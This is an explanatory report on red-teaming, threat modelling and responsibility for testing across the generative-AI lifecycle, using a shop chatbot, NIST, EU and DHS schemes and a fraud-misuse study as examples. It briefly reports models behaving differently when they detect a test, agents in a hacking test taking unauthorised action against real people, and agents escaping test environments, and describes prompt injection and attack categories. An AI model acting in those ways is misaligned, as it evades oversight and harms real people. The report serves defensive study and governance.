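# Red-teaming and threat modelling for generative AI, and who does what across the lifecycle

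## What the activities are and when they take place

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or computer code in response to requests, usually made in ordinary language. The best-known kind, the chatbot, runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous body of writing. A model that can draft a good letter can also give bad medical advice, repeat a slur or help a fraudster write scam messages to pensioners. The companies that build these systems, and the many others that put them into their own products, therefore try to foresee harms, look for them before release and deal with any they missed.

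The five activities are test and evaluation, red-teaming, validation, content moderation and incident response. A threat model, which sets out what could go wrong, comes before all of them. The activities' names come mostly from software engineering and computer security. People use some of them loosely, so an invented example is the easiest way to tell them apart.

### One chatbot, five activities

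Suppose a household-goods shop wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns. It pays an AI company for access to a model rather than training its own, then adds instructions and a link to its order records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey with contributions from more than a hundred experts, uses a very similar case to show how one firm builds a product on another firm's model.

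Somebody at the shop begins by writing a threat model, perhaps a page long, that describes who might cause harm, how they could do it, how the system could help them and what would result. It could include a dishonest customer who talks the chatbot into promising a refund that the shop does not owe, or a stalker who uses the chatbot to learn an ex-partner's new address.

Test and evaluation means measuring what a system can do and how it behaves, against questions set in advance. The shop writes 400 questions with correct answers, runs the questions through the chatbot and counts 372 correct replies. It can run the same questions next month and compare the results. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines evaluation as judging something against documented criteria, and testing as one form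 of evaluation that follows a fixed, repeatable procedure. If the shop interviewed twenty customers about the chatbot, it would be evaluating without testing.

In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries to find ways to make the system cause harm. For example, two employees and a hired tester spend a day playing the dishonest customer and the stalker, adjusting their approach to the chatbot's answers. They finish with a list of failures and a record of how each one happened. The exercise doesn't give them a failure rate, and another team might have found different failures.

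The manager then validates the chatbot. Validation is checking that the evidence supports the claim that a system is fit for its intended use. The chatbot scored 93 per cent, but every question was in English and a fifth of the shop's customers write in Polish, so the evidence does not yet cover the intended use. Engineers distinguish validation from verification, which is checking that a product meets its specification. Validation, as NIST explains, requires knowledge of the particular use and user. The AI company therefore could not validate the shop's chatbot without knowing about the shop, though it could verify its model against its own specification.

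Content moderation begins after launch and involves detecting and acting on harmful requests, outputs or accounts. For example, a filter stops abusive messages, and an account that keeps asking about other people's orders loses its access. Customers can also flag a bad answer with a button.

Incident response means detecting, containing, investigating and reporting an event that caused or nearly caused harm. If the shop's chatbot tells thirty customers that a recalled electric heater is safe, the shop switches the chatbot off, contacts those customers, works out whether the fault lay in its product records or in the model, and tells the AI company and any authority that must be notified. Moderation runs all day and mostly concerns single messages and accounts, while incident response starts when moderation misses something serious.

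### Stages and parties

Bengio and colleagues divide the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. They then "pre-train" a base model on the data, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In "post-training", they refine the model, alternating between adjustments and tests until they are satisfied with the results. They combine the model with other components, such as a chat window, web access and filters, to make a usable system. They then release the system, and afterwards monitor and update it. The stages overlap, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

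To trace harm through a system's whole life, it helps to add planning as the first stage and retirement as the last, and to separate a company's internal use of a system from its release to others.

| Stage | What happens | Where the activities come in |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | An organisation decides what to build or buy, and for whom | First threat model |
| Data and training | The developer gathers and filters data, trains a model and refines it | Tests between rounds of refinement |
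| Testing | The developer, the deployer and sometimes outsiders examine the model or the finished product | Test and evaluation, red-teaming, validation |
| Internal use | The organisation's own staff work with the system | Further tests on real tasks; moderation and incident response can already apply |
| Release | Customers or the public gain access | Final validation before the decision |
| Operation | People use the system and the developer updates it | Content moderation, incident response, fresh tests after changes |
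| Retirement | The organisation withdraws the system | Tests of whatever replaces it |

The shop and the AI company are rarely at the same stage of the lifecycle. When the shop starts planning, the model is already in operation, and the company may update it the week after the chatbot launches. NIST treats evaluation results as valid only for a limited time, because systems and their surroundings change. After an update, the shop's figure of 93 per cent describes the earlier version of the chatbot.

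In this example, the AI company is the developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model. The shop is the deployer, meaning the organisation that puts a model into a product or service. One organisation can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines a developer more broadly, as any organisation that "designs, builds, or adapts" models or systems, which would include a shop that only adapted another organisation's model. The narrower definition used here keeps the two roles separate.

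An outside tester is a government institute, company, research group or individual that tests a system it did not build. Governments also make the rules. In Britain, the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces duties on online services under the Online Safety Act 2023, while a separate state body, the AI Security Institute, tests models. Users make ordinary requests and occasionally malicious ones, and they are often the first to see a failure. Formal schemes of responsibility divide the work among these parties, but the division is seldom obvious from the activity alone. For example, Ofcom's discussion paper *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) allows for either a developer or a deployer to lead a red-team exercise.

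### Why older software testing does not stretch far enough

Language models lack most of the properties that make a simpler program, such as the one that adds up prices in a shop's till, easy to test. The till's programmers know what can go in and what should come out, and the same items always give the same total. They can also test the tax calculation and the discounts separately, then together.

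A generative AI system can receive an unlimited range of inputs, so testers have to sort its behaviour into kinds and sample from each. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, reports interviews with 26 people who practise red-teaming or had taken part in public events. One of them said, "You can't make a judgment on an infinite amount of things." Another practitioner pointed to a problem specific to language models, which receive the operator's instructions and the user's words in the same stream. A user's text can therefore pass for an instruction, so anyone able to use the system can also attack it.

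Outputs also vary. The same question can get differently worded answers on different days, some right and some wrong, so results tend to be what NIST calls tendencies or likelihoods, and the shop's 372 is an estimate. Somebody also has to judge whether each answer is acceptable, which can depend heavily on the request. In February 2024 Google's image generator, Gemini, produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers of several races. Singh and colleagues give the common explanation, which is that a hidden correction added words about diversity to users' requests so that, for example, pictures of chief executives would not all show white men. The correction would have passed a test that asked only for pictures of chief executives.

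Engineers also cannot easily check a model part by part. Its behaviour comes from training data too extensive for anyone to review, and NIST observes that methods for testing components separately are often hard to apply to AI or need adapting.

The fourth problem is that many products can depend on the same model. A few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one of them can spread to everything built on it. The developer knows the model but not the shop using it, while the shop knows its customers but cannot see how the model was trained, so each lacks information it needs for a proper test. This seems harder to solve than the other three problems, since better test questions will not supply that information.

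A model can also score well on benchmarks, the standard question sets that developers use to compare systems, and still be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Models have also become more likely to detect that a task is a test and to behave differently when they do.

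Red-teaming filled part of this gap. A practitioner working on AI safety told Singh and colleagues that good evaluations for generative models did not yet exist, and so "red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent". Red-teaming was by then an old technique that had come from another field.

### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" dates from US military planning in the early 1960s. In Cold War simulations, some run by the RAND Corporation, a think tank, a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, had a red team and a blue team argue over which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. The purpose was to make someone responsible for finding flaws in the plan.

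Computer security adopted the idea and made it more literal. In that field, a red team is a group of skilled intruders who try to break into an organisation's networks, or sometimes its buildings, at the organisation's request and often without warning to the staff who defend them.

Threat modelling developed within computer security. After people began sharing computers in the 1960s, some looked for ways to abuse that access, and engineers gradually worked out methods for anticipating such abuse. In 1994 Edward Amoroso described the "threat tree", a branching diagram of how an attacker might exploit a system. Bruce Schneier's attack trees of 1998 put the attacker's goal at the root and the possible ways of reaching it at the leaves. In 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg of Microsoft drew up STRIDE, a checklist of six types of attack that includes tampering with data and pretending to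 be somebody else.

In all these methods, the computer system is the thing under threat. Generative AI added a second case, in which the system works as built and the threat is to people rather than to the system. Bengio and colleagues accordingly define threat modelling broadly, as a structured process for mapping how AI-related risks may materialise, and they cite Meta's use of it to anticipate how people might misuse its models. A threat model for AI can therefore cover harm to a fraud victim or, at the extreme, to the targets of a chemical or biological weapon.

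Red-teaming widened in the same direction. In 2018 Microsoft set up an AI red team whose remit covered offensive and false content as well as security flaws. According to Singh and colleagues, three of the large developers followed in 2022: Google DeepMind used one language model to generate test cases for another, OpenAI brought in experts to examine its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and judge for themselves what counted as harmful. When ChatGPT appeared that November, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming", according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). The following August, attendees at the hacker conference DEF CON publicly red-teamed models from eight developers.

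### What counts as red-teaming

*Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside companies, finds that the term now covers security testing, audits for discrimination and the detection of harmful outputs, which is close to content moderation. No definition is generally accepted, and two published ones differ widely.

Ofcom treats red-teaming as one of several ways to evaluate a model, one that "seeks to find vulnerabilities". In practice, testers enter a series of prompts and check whether the model generates harmful content. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the core of the activity as "emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems". The shop's testers could satisfy Ofcom's description by prompting the chatbot and reading its replies, but Microsoft's would also require them to attack the login page and the link to the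 delivery records, so the chatbot could fail even if all its replies were harmless.

A third definition, intended to be very broad, came from US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which a new administration revoked in January 2025. The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes the definition at length. The order described adversarial methods as typical, which allowed for exercises without them.

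The main disagreement is over whether red-teaming has to be adversarial. At a workshop that CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, held in December 2024, participants generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods. Singh and colleagues disagree because the practice now includes protecting ordinary users from harms that no attacker intends. Some security professionals object to this broader use of the term. One told Singh and colleagues that much so-called red-teaming of AI was only "scanning for normal things that should have been done prior to release", whereas a real red team looks for what nobody has considered. The term's history supports the security professionals. But a chatbot can do harm with no attacker present, so developers have to search for such harms anyway, and they would need another word for that search if the definition excluded it.

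Without a shared definition of red-teaming, a customer who hears that a system was red-teamed cannot tell what the testers examined. CSET points out that people often take red-teaming as a guarantee, although an exercise can prove only that weaknesses exist, not that there are none. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) adds that current exercises favour risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have already caused public controversy.

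The neighbouring terms are not fully settled either. In August 2026, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and its first request for comments was on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

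## Who is responsible for what at each stage

An organisation has to assign these activities to somebody, whatever it calls them. Published schemes divide the work differently. NIST sorts it by type of task, the European Commission by position within a company, auditors by independence from the people who run the risk, and the US Department of Homeland Security by place in the supply chain. None covers every party at every stage.

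### The NIST framework and its profile for generative AI

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations that design, develop or use AI. The framework groups the work under four headings: govern (set policies and roles), map (work out the context and possible harms), measure (test and track) and manage (act on the results). In July 2024 NIST added a companion volume, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, which suggests actions against twelve risks, including CBRN misuse, false answers and leaks of personal data. According to an anonymous online guide, *NIST AI 600-1*, the profile was unchanged in early 2026 and no extension to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had been announced.

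The profile labels each group of actions with the kinds of work involved, such as "AI design", "AI deployment", "governance and oversight" or "TEVV" (testing, evaluation, validation and verification). The people who design the system do the threat modelling. Governance staff set how well a system must perform before the organisation deploys it, and plan how to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. Before work starts on a highly capable model, they also plan periodic tests for dangerous CBRN and hacking abilities. Developers, subject experts and testing staff carry out regular adversarial testing. Security red-teaming also involves the people who deploy and operate the system, so it can continue after launch.

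The profile suggests that people who red-team a model or run similar exercises should not have worked directly on developing it. It also suggests that testers share their results with whoever has authority to approve the release, though NIST leaves each organisation to decide who that is. Finally, it suggests not judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests, which would rule out approving a chatbot because it did well in a demonstration.

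Governance staff decide who will report incidents to other organisations and the people affected. The profile lists the minimum details for an incident report, such as the system, the date, what happened and who was harmed. Afterwards, staff review how they handled the incident and correct the procedure.

The labels describe kinds of work rather than companies or jobs, so they are of limited use for dividing responsibility. For the household-goods shop, "AI deployment" plainly means the shop, but "TEVV" could mean the shop, the AI company or a hired tester. NIST acknowledges that actions suited to developers may not suit deployers, and leaves organisations to work out which apply to them. The shop and the AI company could both follow the profile carefully, each assuming that the other was testing the chatbot in Polish.

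### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One part of it, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models and addresses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that those models could cause. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to between five and fifteen companies.

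Under Commitment 8, companies that sign the Code define four responsibilities for this risk and say who holds each. The Code includes an example arrangement, and a company that follows it as appropriate to its risks can presume it has met the requirement.

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. It goes to a committee of the board's supervisory members, such as a risk or audit committee, or to an independent council.
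- **Ownership** means managing the risk, including the response to serious incidents. It goes to the executives whose departments create the risk, such as the head of research or head of product, who pass narrower duties down to the managers of particular products or research areas.
- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners and checking on them, including by carrying out risk assessments. It goes to another executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
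- **Assurance** means giving the board evidence that the whole arrangement is adequate. It goes to someone such as a chief audit executive, backed by an internal audit team and, where appropriate, outside auditors.

Smaller companies can simplify this. A single board member can take on the oversight, for example, and the board can periodically assess the arrangement itself.

The separation between owners and monitors matters most when a launch date is close. A head of product who delays a model to repeat a safety test may lose customers to a competitor, whereas a chief risk officer has no product to sell. Both still answer to the same chief executive, so the Code also covers resources and culture. The board oversees whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power affects test results as well as speed, and the AI Security Institute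 reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on it changed the abilities testers measured in AI agents. The Code's signs of a healthy culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take concerns to the authorities.

Unlike the NIST profile, Commitment 8 makes particular people answerable for risk. But it leaves the company to assign individual tests, and it does not specify whether the red team should work for the head of product or the chief risk officer. It also does not apply to the shop, because the safety chapter covers developers of advanced models, not companies that build ordinary products on them.

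### Three lines and internal audit

The Code's arrangement resembles the "three lines" model, which banks and other large companies have used for years. The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, publishes the best-known version. The first line is the managers and staff who run an activity and own its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge them. The third line is the internal auditors, who check the work of both groups and report to the board.

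A red team could belong to either of the first two lines. If it works for the product department, its manager is probably also responsible for the launch date. If it works for the chief risk officer, its manager can report a serious failure without delaying a project of their own. The testers might type the same prompts in either case. A small deployer can seldom separate these roles. At the shop, the manager who wants the chatbot running before Christmas also decides whether it is ready, but could at least follow NIST's advice and have someone who did not set up the chatbot test it.

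AI companies have less experience with internal audit than with testing. The most advanced developers were already hiring outsiders to test particular abilities and obtaining certificates for their computer security. However, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about a company's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework. An internal auditor could do this work with better access to staff and records than most outsiders get.

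Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the company's governance. An audit of the model might check whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect its real behaviour and whether filters stop harmful answers. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change. An audit of the surrounding systems covers controls such as access restrictions, activity logs and incident response. These controls change more slowly, and auditors with ordinary experience of computer security can do much of the work. A governance audit examines who may approve a release, who may override a safety decision and how a warning reaches the board. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and longest-lasting kind. However, a company could pass one and still have a dangerous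 model, which is a good argument for combining all three despite the cost.

Audits are also hard to schedule. The paper gives an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so an auditor who came once a year would find about three new models each time. More frequent audits would take more time from the people who build and test the models.

Independence also trades off against secrecy. An outside firm has less reason to please the company, but every outsider who can see the code or the model's inner workings adds to the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives each only the access they need. They reason from auditing standards and practice in other industries, so their ratings of cost and delay are judgements rather than results from a trial at an AI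 company. They also cite the researcher Jonas Schuett, who doubts how independent an auditor can be in a fast-moving company led by its founder. Having the auditor report to the board would help little if the founder controlled the board.

### Developers, cloud providers and deployers

Commitment 8 and the three lines divide work within one company, but an AI product usually depends on several companies. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) addressed this in its voluntary *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (November 2024), which covers services such as electricity, water and transport.

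Cloud providers, which rent out the computers that train and run models, secure their data centres, control who has access and watch for suspicious activity. Developers design models securely, test them for dangerous capabilities, bias and other failures, and support independent assessment of models that pose greater risks. Deployers, which are the owners and operators of infrastructure, protect their systems and their customers' data, tell the public how they use AI and monitor how well it performs. The framework also gives roles to government and to civil society, including universities and research groups.

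Under the DHS scheme, deployers share what they learn in operation with developers. This gives developers some of the knowledge of customers that they otherwise lack, but taking part is voluntary for both.

Contracts offer a firmer basis. NIST recommends that an organisation check a supplier against databases of past incidents before buying, and insist on clauses that let it evaluate the supplier's processes. The buyer should ask for notice of serious incidents and watch for unusual terms that shift or postpone liability. It should also decide beforehand who will lead the response to an incident, rehearse the plan and keep a fallback, such as having people do the work by hand. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary of the guidance, also mentions accountants' attestation reports, which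 let a buyer rely on an independent examination of the supplier instead of doing its own. A hospital group could probably negotiate most of these terms, but the shop, which buys access online on the AI company's standard terms, probably could not. It would have to rely on its own tests and its fallback.

The deployer has more work to do if it changes the model. Many deployers "fine-tune" a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples, and this can weaken the developer's safeguards. NIST therefore recommends retesting fine-tuned models, and reassessing the risks when anyone moves a model into a new field. In the EU, the developer of an advanced model has to consider in advance what products others may build on it, and tell those firms where to report serious incidents, though the deployer still has to notice them.

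### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its answers. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that these developers may use different safeguards from developers that keep the weights private and let customers send requests over the internet.

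*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, describes five practices against CBRN misuse and cyberattacks. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, adjust the model's behaviour after its initial training, monitor its use, control who has access, and evaluate it before deployment. Once the weights are public, developers cannot monitor use or revoke access when people run the model on their own computers. The effects of data filtering and behavioural adjustments remain in each copy, but they may not last. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that data filtering worked well on open-weight protein models but would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

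Whoever runs the downloaded copy therefore becomes responsible for content moderation and incident response. A responsible deployer can do this work, but someone who downloaded the model to misuse it will not.

The EU Code reflects part of this change. Developers' duty to protect a model from theft ends when they publish its weights, since nothing secret remains to steal. The Code also lists withdrawing or recalling a model among possible responses to unacceptable risk, but a recall does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Evaluation before release is therefore much more important than it is for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. One precaution in the Code is to give a few vetted users access first and release the weights later. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee,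 lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework.

### The schemes side by side

The table below combines the NIST profile, the safety chapter of the EU Code and the DHS framework. A dash means that none of them specifically assigns that activity to anyone at that stage. The EU entries apply only to the most advanced models, and the DHS entry only to critical infrastructure.

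| Stage | Threat modelling | Testing and red-teaming | Validation and the decision to proceed | Content moderation | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | NIST: design staff | NIST: governance staff plan the tests | NIST: governance staff set the minimum results | NIST: development, deployment and governance staff write the rules of use | NIST: governance staff set the procedures |
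| Data and training | — | EU Code: developer runs lighter tests | EU Code: developer decides whether to continue | — | EU Code: executive in charge of research or product |
| Testing | EU Code: developer writes risk scenarios | NIST: people who did not develop the model | NIST: testing staff and subject experts | — | EU Code: same executive |
| Internal use | — | EU Code: developer runs lighter tests | EU Code: developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | — | EU Code: same executive |
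| Release | — | NIST: testers send results to whoever approves release | EU Code: developer decides whether the risk is acceptable | — | EU Code: same executive |
| Operation | EU Code: developer, after major changes | EU Code: developer and outside evaluators; DHS: deployer tracks performance | EU Code: developer reviews its earlier reasons | NIST: deployment and operation staff count violations and requests to remove content | EU Code: same executive; NIST: deployer plans for faults in a supplier's model |
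| Retirement | — | NIST: deployment, operation and testing staff test the fallback | — | — | — |

Some of the dashes are harmless, since a model still in training has no customers whose messages anyone could moderate. The dashes in the internal-use row are more worrying, because a company's own staff can misuse a model, and the model can cause damage while working for them. Retirement also receives little attention. NIST recommends that organisations consider data leaks, other systems that depend on the retired one and users' emotional attachment to it, but these suggestions do not assign any of the five activities.

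Even where a cell is filled, people may not know how to do the work. NIST (2026) reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment, drawing on three workshops and a literature search. It recorded repeated calls for more guidance on methods, including how to monitor incidents.

Governments hardly appear in the table because these schemes mostly assign work to companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) adds a public role. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Britain has no equivalent law, so the AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The parliamentary committee points out that voluntary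 cooperation does not guarantee access or action when the Institute and the company disagree about a model's safety.

### Risks that arise before release

Most of these schemes treat release as the main checkpoint. By October 2026, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had concluded that this was too late for some risks. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that rapid progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, "especially with risks now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

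Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During internal use, the developer is also the deployer and its employees are the users, so there are no customers to complain and no other company to ask questions before signing a contract.

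Testing can cause harm too. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee refers to other agents that broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems. A scheme that treats testing only as protection against later harm does not assign responsibility for harm caused by the test itself.

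The EU Code deals with risks before release better than a scheme built entirely around release would. Signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life, and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They also track serious incidents from the start. But the full assessment is required only before the model goes on the market and after certain major changes. Until then, developers can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points they chose in advance. They normally send their report on the model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, when it goes on the market. Staff could therefore use a powerful model that has passed only the lighter tests for six weeks before the AI Office receives a report on it.

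The NIST profile has a similar imbalance. Much of its testing advice concerns the period just before deployment, although it also includes a test plan that governance staff write before development and a plan for halting development. An organisation could fix this without rewriting the profile by treating the first internal use as a deployment, so that the same tests and approvals would come weeks or months earlier.

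Divisions by role need less adjustment. A chief risk officer can challenge the head of research during training as well as before a launch, and an auditor can check who has access to an unreleased model. Auditing the model itself is harder at this stage. Gomez and colleagues warn that it may be infeasible while developers are changing a model quickly, so auditors would have to rely more on the controls around it.

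Developers have begun to add their own earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's safeguards by stage. During research, staff keep models in sandboxes (closed computing environments). During internal use, they test whether a model behaves as intended and monitor it closely, which addresses one of the gaps in the table. After release, they add protection against misuse by the public. Two months earlier, the company had argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Ideally, each document would be a "safety case", a full, evidence-based argument like those that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare. OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration,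 partly because new abilities can make a model's behaviour hard to predict.

Independent testers have mostly examined models from outside the company and shortly before deployment, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The paper proposes placing them inside developers, with access similar to an employee's. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The British committee includes weak controls on training, containment and internal use among its ten gaps, and wants the government to close them. The AI Security Institute plans to work with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, but it is not seeking to impose requirements. For now, British rules therefore leave most decisions about a model in development to the company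 building it.

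## How threat models are built, with CBRN misuse as the main example

A company that decides for itself whether a model is safe enough to keep developing has to know which dangers to look for, and it works those out in a threat model. The household-goods shop could write one in an afternoon, because shop workers are familiar with dishonest customers. A developer worried about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons uses much the same method, but its task is harder because the people it fears are few and secretive, some of the relevant knowledge is a state secret, and there are hardly any past cases to study.

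### Threats to the system and threats through it

Some attackers want to steal, corrupt or take control of the system itself. Security engineers have decades of practice with such threats, and much of it carries over to AI. Microsoft's STRIDE checklist is named after six kinds of attack: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers the attacker should not have). A team diagrams its product and considers all six wherever data passes from one part to another. At the shop, a thief might pose as another customer, alter the product records that the chatbot reads, deny having received a refund, extract home addresses, swamp the chatbot with messages until it stops answering, or gain the power to approve refunds.

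STRIDE has no separate category for weaknesses specific to machine learning, such as a model's reliance on training data that an outsider may have corrupted. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, covers these in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups known techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from scouting the target to causing damage, and includes case studies of real attacks and researchers' demonstrations. A team can use STRIDE to imagine possible attacks, then compare its list with those that ATLAS records people carrying out.

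Other threats involve using the system to harm someone, as when a fraudster asks a general-purpose chatbot for a persuasive letter to a pensioner. STRIDE is little help here because the steps that lead to harm involve the post, a frightened victim and a bank rather than the software. The analyst has to describe how the crime works, and needs advice from someone who knows about crime to do so.

Stealing a model to misuse it involves both kinds of threat, because a thief with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, therefore requires safeguards against both theft and misuse for any model that could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon.

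### From an actor to a test question

A threat model for misuse begins with an actor, whom analysts describe by skill, money and helpers because these determine what the actor could do without AI. Analysts then add a goal, such as stealing the money in a victim's bank account, and divide the route to it into stages. The most useful part of the exercise is asking what, if anything, would currently stop the actor at each stage. For example, a model that writes fluent letters may greatly help a criminal who does not speak the victim's language, but it adds little for one who already writes such letters.

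The analysts then judge what the model could add at the sticking point, beyond what a search engine or textbook offers, and how severe the harm would be if the whole route succeeded. Finally, they write down the question to test, which is usually whether the model can get the person past that point.

Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) followed these steps at the UK's AI Security Institute in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They chose three crimes that are common and costly in Britain. The first, romance fraud, in which a criminal feigns affection to get money, costs victims £106 million a year. The second, impersonating a chief executive to trick an employee into paying, causes average losses of more than £10,000. The third was identity theft, and identity fraud makes up 59 per cent of reported cases.

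For each crime, the researchers imagined three kinds of offender: a lone criminal with little technical skill, a lone criminal with programming or security knowledge, and an organised group whose members might specialise. They used British fraud law and records of real incidents to work out the route to harm, which they divided into six stages: planning, gathering information about the target, faking an identity or document, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and scaling up to more victims. Law enforcement officers and policy officials checked that the scenarios resembled real crime.

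The researchers then tested whether a model would produce material that a criminal could use as it stood, and whether it would gather information better than an ordinary web search. They put twelve fixed requests, two for each stage, to fourteen language models under varying conditions. This produced 20,088 evaluations, each scored on two six-point scales. A two on the information scale means nothing better than basic search results. GPT-4.1 did the scoring, after the researchers had compared its scores with those of human experts. It matched the experts' consistency on information but fell somewhat short of it on usable material.

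Most replies were of little use to a criminal, with 88.5 per cent scoring two or less for usable material and 67.5 per cent scoring two or less for information. Models retrained to remove their safeguards were more helpful, and 22.5 per cent of their replies contained material ready for immediate use or something more advanced, compared with 5.6 per cent across all models. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, reports no similar rise in harmful help from larger and newer models. This is a problem for a developer whose threat model covers only its own product, because a fraudster would do better to use another developer's model with the safeguards removed.

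The study measured how much models helped with the stages of a crime, but it didn't test whether a victim would have paid. The requests were also fixed, whereas a real criminal would adapt them to the model's replies. Mai and colleagues tested only text, although many newer frauds rely on generated voices, pictures or video. The highest scores required a model to build tools that could carry out parts of the crime, which hardly any of these models did. It would be wrong to assume that newer AI agents would also score low.

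### Putting numbers on a scenario

A developer with twenty scenarios has to decide which to test first, so analysts often try to put a number on each. In its usual form, the estimate for one scenario multiplies three quantities:

extra harm per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without it) × harm per success

To illustrate with invented figures for the impersonated chief executive, suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs £10,000. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed without AI and 1.5 per cent succeed with it, annual losses are £100,000 without AI and £150,000 with it. The extra harm from AI is therefore £50,000 a year (1,000 × 0.005 × £10,000).

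The formula holds the number of attempts and the harm per success constant, but AI could change both. If cheap, fluent messages doubled the attempts to 2,000, total losses would reach £300,000 and the extra harm would be £200,000, four times the first answer. A fuller estimate lets every term vary and compares total harm with AI to total harm without it.

Tests of a model mostly help estimate the middle term, the change in the chance of success, and often only through a stand-in such as an exam score. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises hacking tests on these grounds and proposes also assessing how attackers operate and what damage they would do, alongside what the model can do.

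For a weapon that could kill thousands, attempts are very rare and the harm is enormous, and small disagreements about either can greatly change the estimated risk. If one expert expects an attempt every year and another expects one every ten years, and they also differ tenfold on how much AI improves the chance of success, their risk estimates can differ a hundredfold even if they agree on the number of casualties.

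### Novices, skilled groups and new weapons

Developers that model CBRN misuse usually treat novices and skilled groups separately, because the two lack different things. A novice with a basic scientific education lacks the knowledge that any specialist has, and also practical skill, which people acquire more by practice and correction than by reading. A model might help by explaining and pointing out mistakes, and if it did this very well it could greatly improve the novice's chances of success. A well-funded group with trained staff already has that knowledge and skill, and may lack only one or two people with very rare expertise, so the same tutoring could leave its chances unchanged.

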